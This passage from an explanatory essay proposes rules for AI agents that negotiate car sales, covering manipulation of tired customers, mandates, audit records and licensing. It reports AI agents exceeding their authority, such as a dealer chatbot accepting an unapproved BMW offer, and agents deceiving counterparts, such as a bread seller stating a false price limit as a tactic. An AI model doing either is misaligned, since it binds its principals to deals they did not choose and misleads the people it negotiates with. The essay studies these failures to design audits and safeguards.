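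Anthropic's constitution has a related test, quoted in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*. It is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude tries to influence people in ways it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, or that it expects would upset them if they found out. An agent that keeps pushing because the other person seems too tired to argue fails both parts of this test.

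An auditor could test for breaches by running the agent on pairs of conversations that contain the same offers but in which only one customer shows signs of exhaustion. The agent's replies vary from run to run, so the auditor would need many pairs. A consistently higher price for tired customers would be good evidence of a breach. A single conversation would prove little, since the agent might have had another reason to refuse a lower price.

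Customers would gain nothing by faking distress if the rule only required the agent to treat them as it would treat someone rested. Specifying what the agent must ignore is harder. The late hour, short replies and a Monday deadline may all predict that Dana will pay more, and each may reflect either distress or a real need for the car. If the dealer removed the late hour from the agent's data, a model trained for profit could still learn to recognise tired customers by their short replies. The rule would also make the agent look for confusion to correct, so Dana would have to accept closer observation for her own protection.

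### Do not exceed the mandate

The chatbot Quinn agreed to an offer for a BMW that the dealership then tried to withdraw. The dealership faced a price it hadn't meant to pay, and the customer, Giacomelli, couldn't rely on what he had been told. A mandate, which sets out what an agent may agree to, protects the principal from a bad deal and lets the counterpart rely on the agent's promises.

This is the easiest of the five rules to enforce. Ordinary software can compare each offer with the approved terms before it goes out and block any that falls outside them. Such a check would have stopped the salt buyer's agent from paying $6.50.

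Waiting for a manager to approve an offer outside the agent's mandate can lose the sale. Suppose the agent may go down to $10,500 and Dana offers $10,300, which would still earn the dealer $1,300 more than the auction. If the manager can't approve the offer until morning, and there is a one-in-ten chance that Dana buys another car first, waiting costs the dealer $130 on average. A wider mandate would avoid the delay but leave more room for mistakes.

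The other side also needs to know that an agent has authority. In his interview with Kern, Shefska accepted that dealers have good reason to verify this. He pointed to the Personal Agent Protocol, a project by Sierra and Meta that would let businesses recognise authorised agents. But an agent that showed its whole mandate would reveal its limit, so it would be safer for the agent to confirm only that it may accept the current offer.

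The weakness of this rule for Dana is that the dealer writes the mandate. An agent told to "hold firm if the customer seems rushed" stays within its authority when it does so. A signed mandate would still help her in one way, because the manager who signed it could not later claim that nobody had chosen that instruction.

### Keep a record that can be audited

Without a record, an auditor could test how the agent behaves in general but could seldom prove what it did to Dana. The record should contain the messages, the data and estimate behind each price, and the agent's instructions. It should also include discarded drafts, since an agent can mislead by what it leaves out.

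An agent's private planning notes can also reveal that it stated a limit as a tactic. Just before the bread seller wrote that it couldn't go below $2.30, it noted, "I'll counter at $2.30 to signal we're close to a deal." But such notes may not capture everything that influenced a model, so their absence would not prove that the agent was honest.

An auditor wouldn't have to read every record to deter lying. If a lie earns the dealer $180 and the penalty is $1,000, lying loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 18%. Checking one negotiation in five would be enough if the auditor recognised every lie. If the auditor missed half of them, it would have to check more than 36% of negotiations.

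Storing records is a small expense for the dealer compared with the risk that they could be used as evidence against it. A leak could also expose the dealer's negotiating limits and Dana's personal data. To guard against altered records, the agent could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that would no longer match if the record changed. Dana's own copy of the messages would show whether any were missing from the dealer's records.

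The strongest objection is that auditors may disagree about what a record shows. In the same set of conversations, one AI judge classified 3% of sellers as lying and another classified 25%. Auditors can more easily determine whether another buyer mentioned by the agent existed, or whether the agent's price changed when the only difference was that the person showed signs of exhaustion.

### If other agents don't follow the rules

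An agent that follows all five rules may lose to one that doesn't. If one dealer earns $1,800 per customer by lying and an honest rival earns $1,620, the liar can spend the extra $180 on advertising or better cars.

So far, the advantage of ruthlessness looks small. Colliander reports that in Project Swap, agents told to be ruthless did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a more capable model gained six times as much. In Project Deal, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. A dealer with an honest but capable agent may do better than one with a dishonest but weaker agent.

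However, telling an agent to be ruthless is not the same as permitting it to lie. These agents also had not been trained to make a profit, and that training made sellers less honest in *Used Car Salesbots?*. The pressure to break the rules could grow as more dealers train their agents this way. A marketplace or law that bound every dealer would remove the honest dealer's disadvantage if it caught enough cheats.

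A restrained agent doesn't have to be trusting. It can keep its limit secret, demand proof of a rival offer, ignore commands hidden in messages and walk away. If Dana sent an agent of her own, it could protect her in these ways without lying.

Licensing could help enforce the rules. Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers compared AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass an exam and seek the best available price for their clients. The researchers suggested a similar certificate for AI agents, and a test of whether an agent has understood its client. To protect Dana, the exam would also have to test how the agent treats the other side. An examiner could test an agent in thousands of practice negotiations, but a dealer could rewrite the agent's instructions the next day. The certificate would therefore have to cover both the model and its instructions, and lapse when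 either changed.
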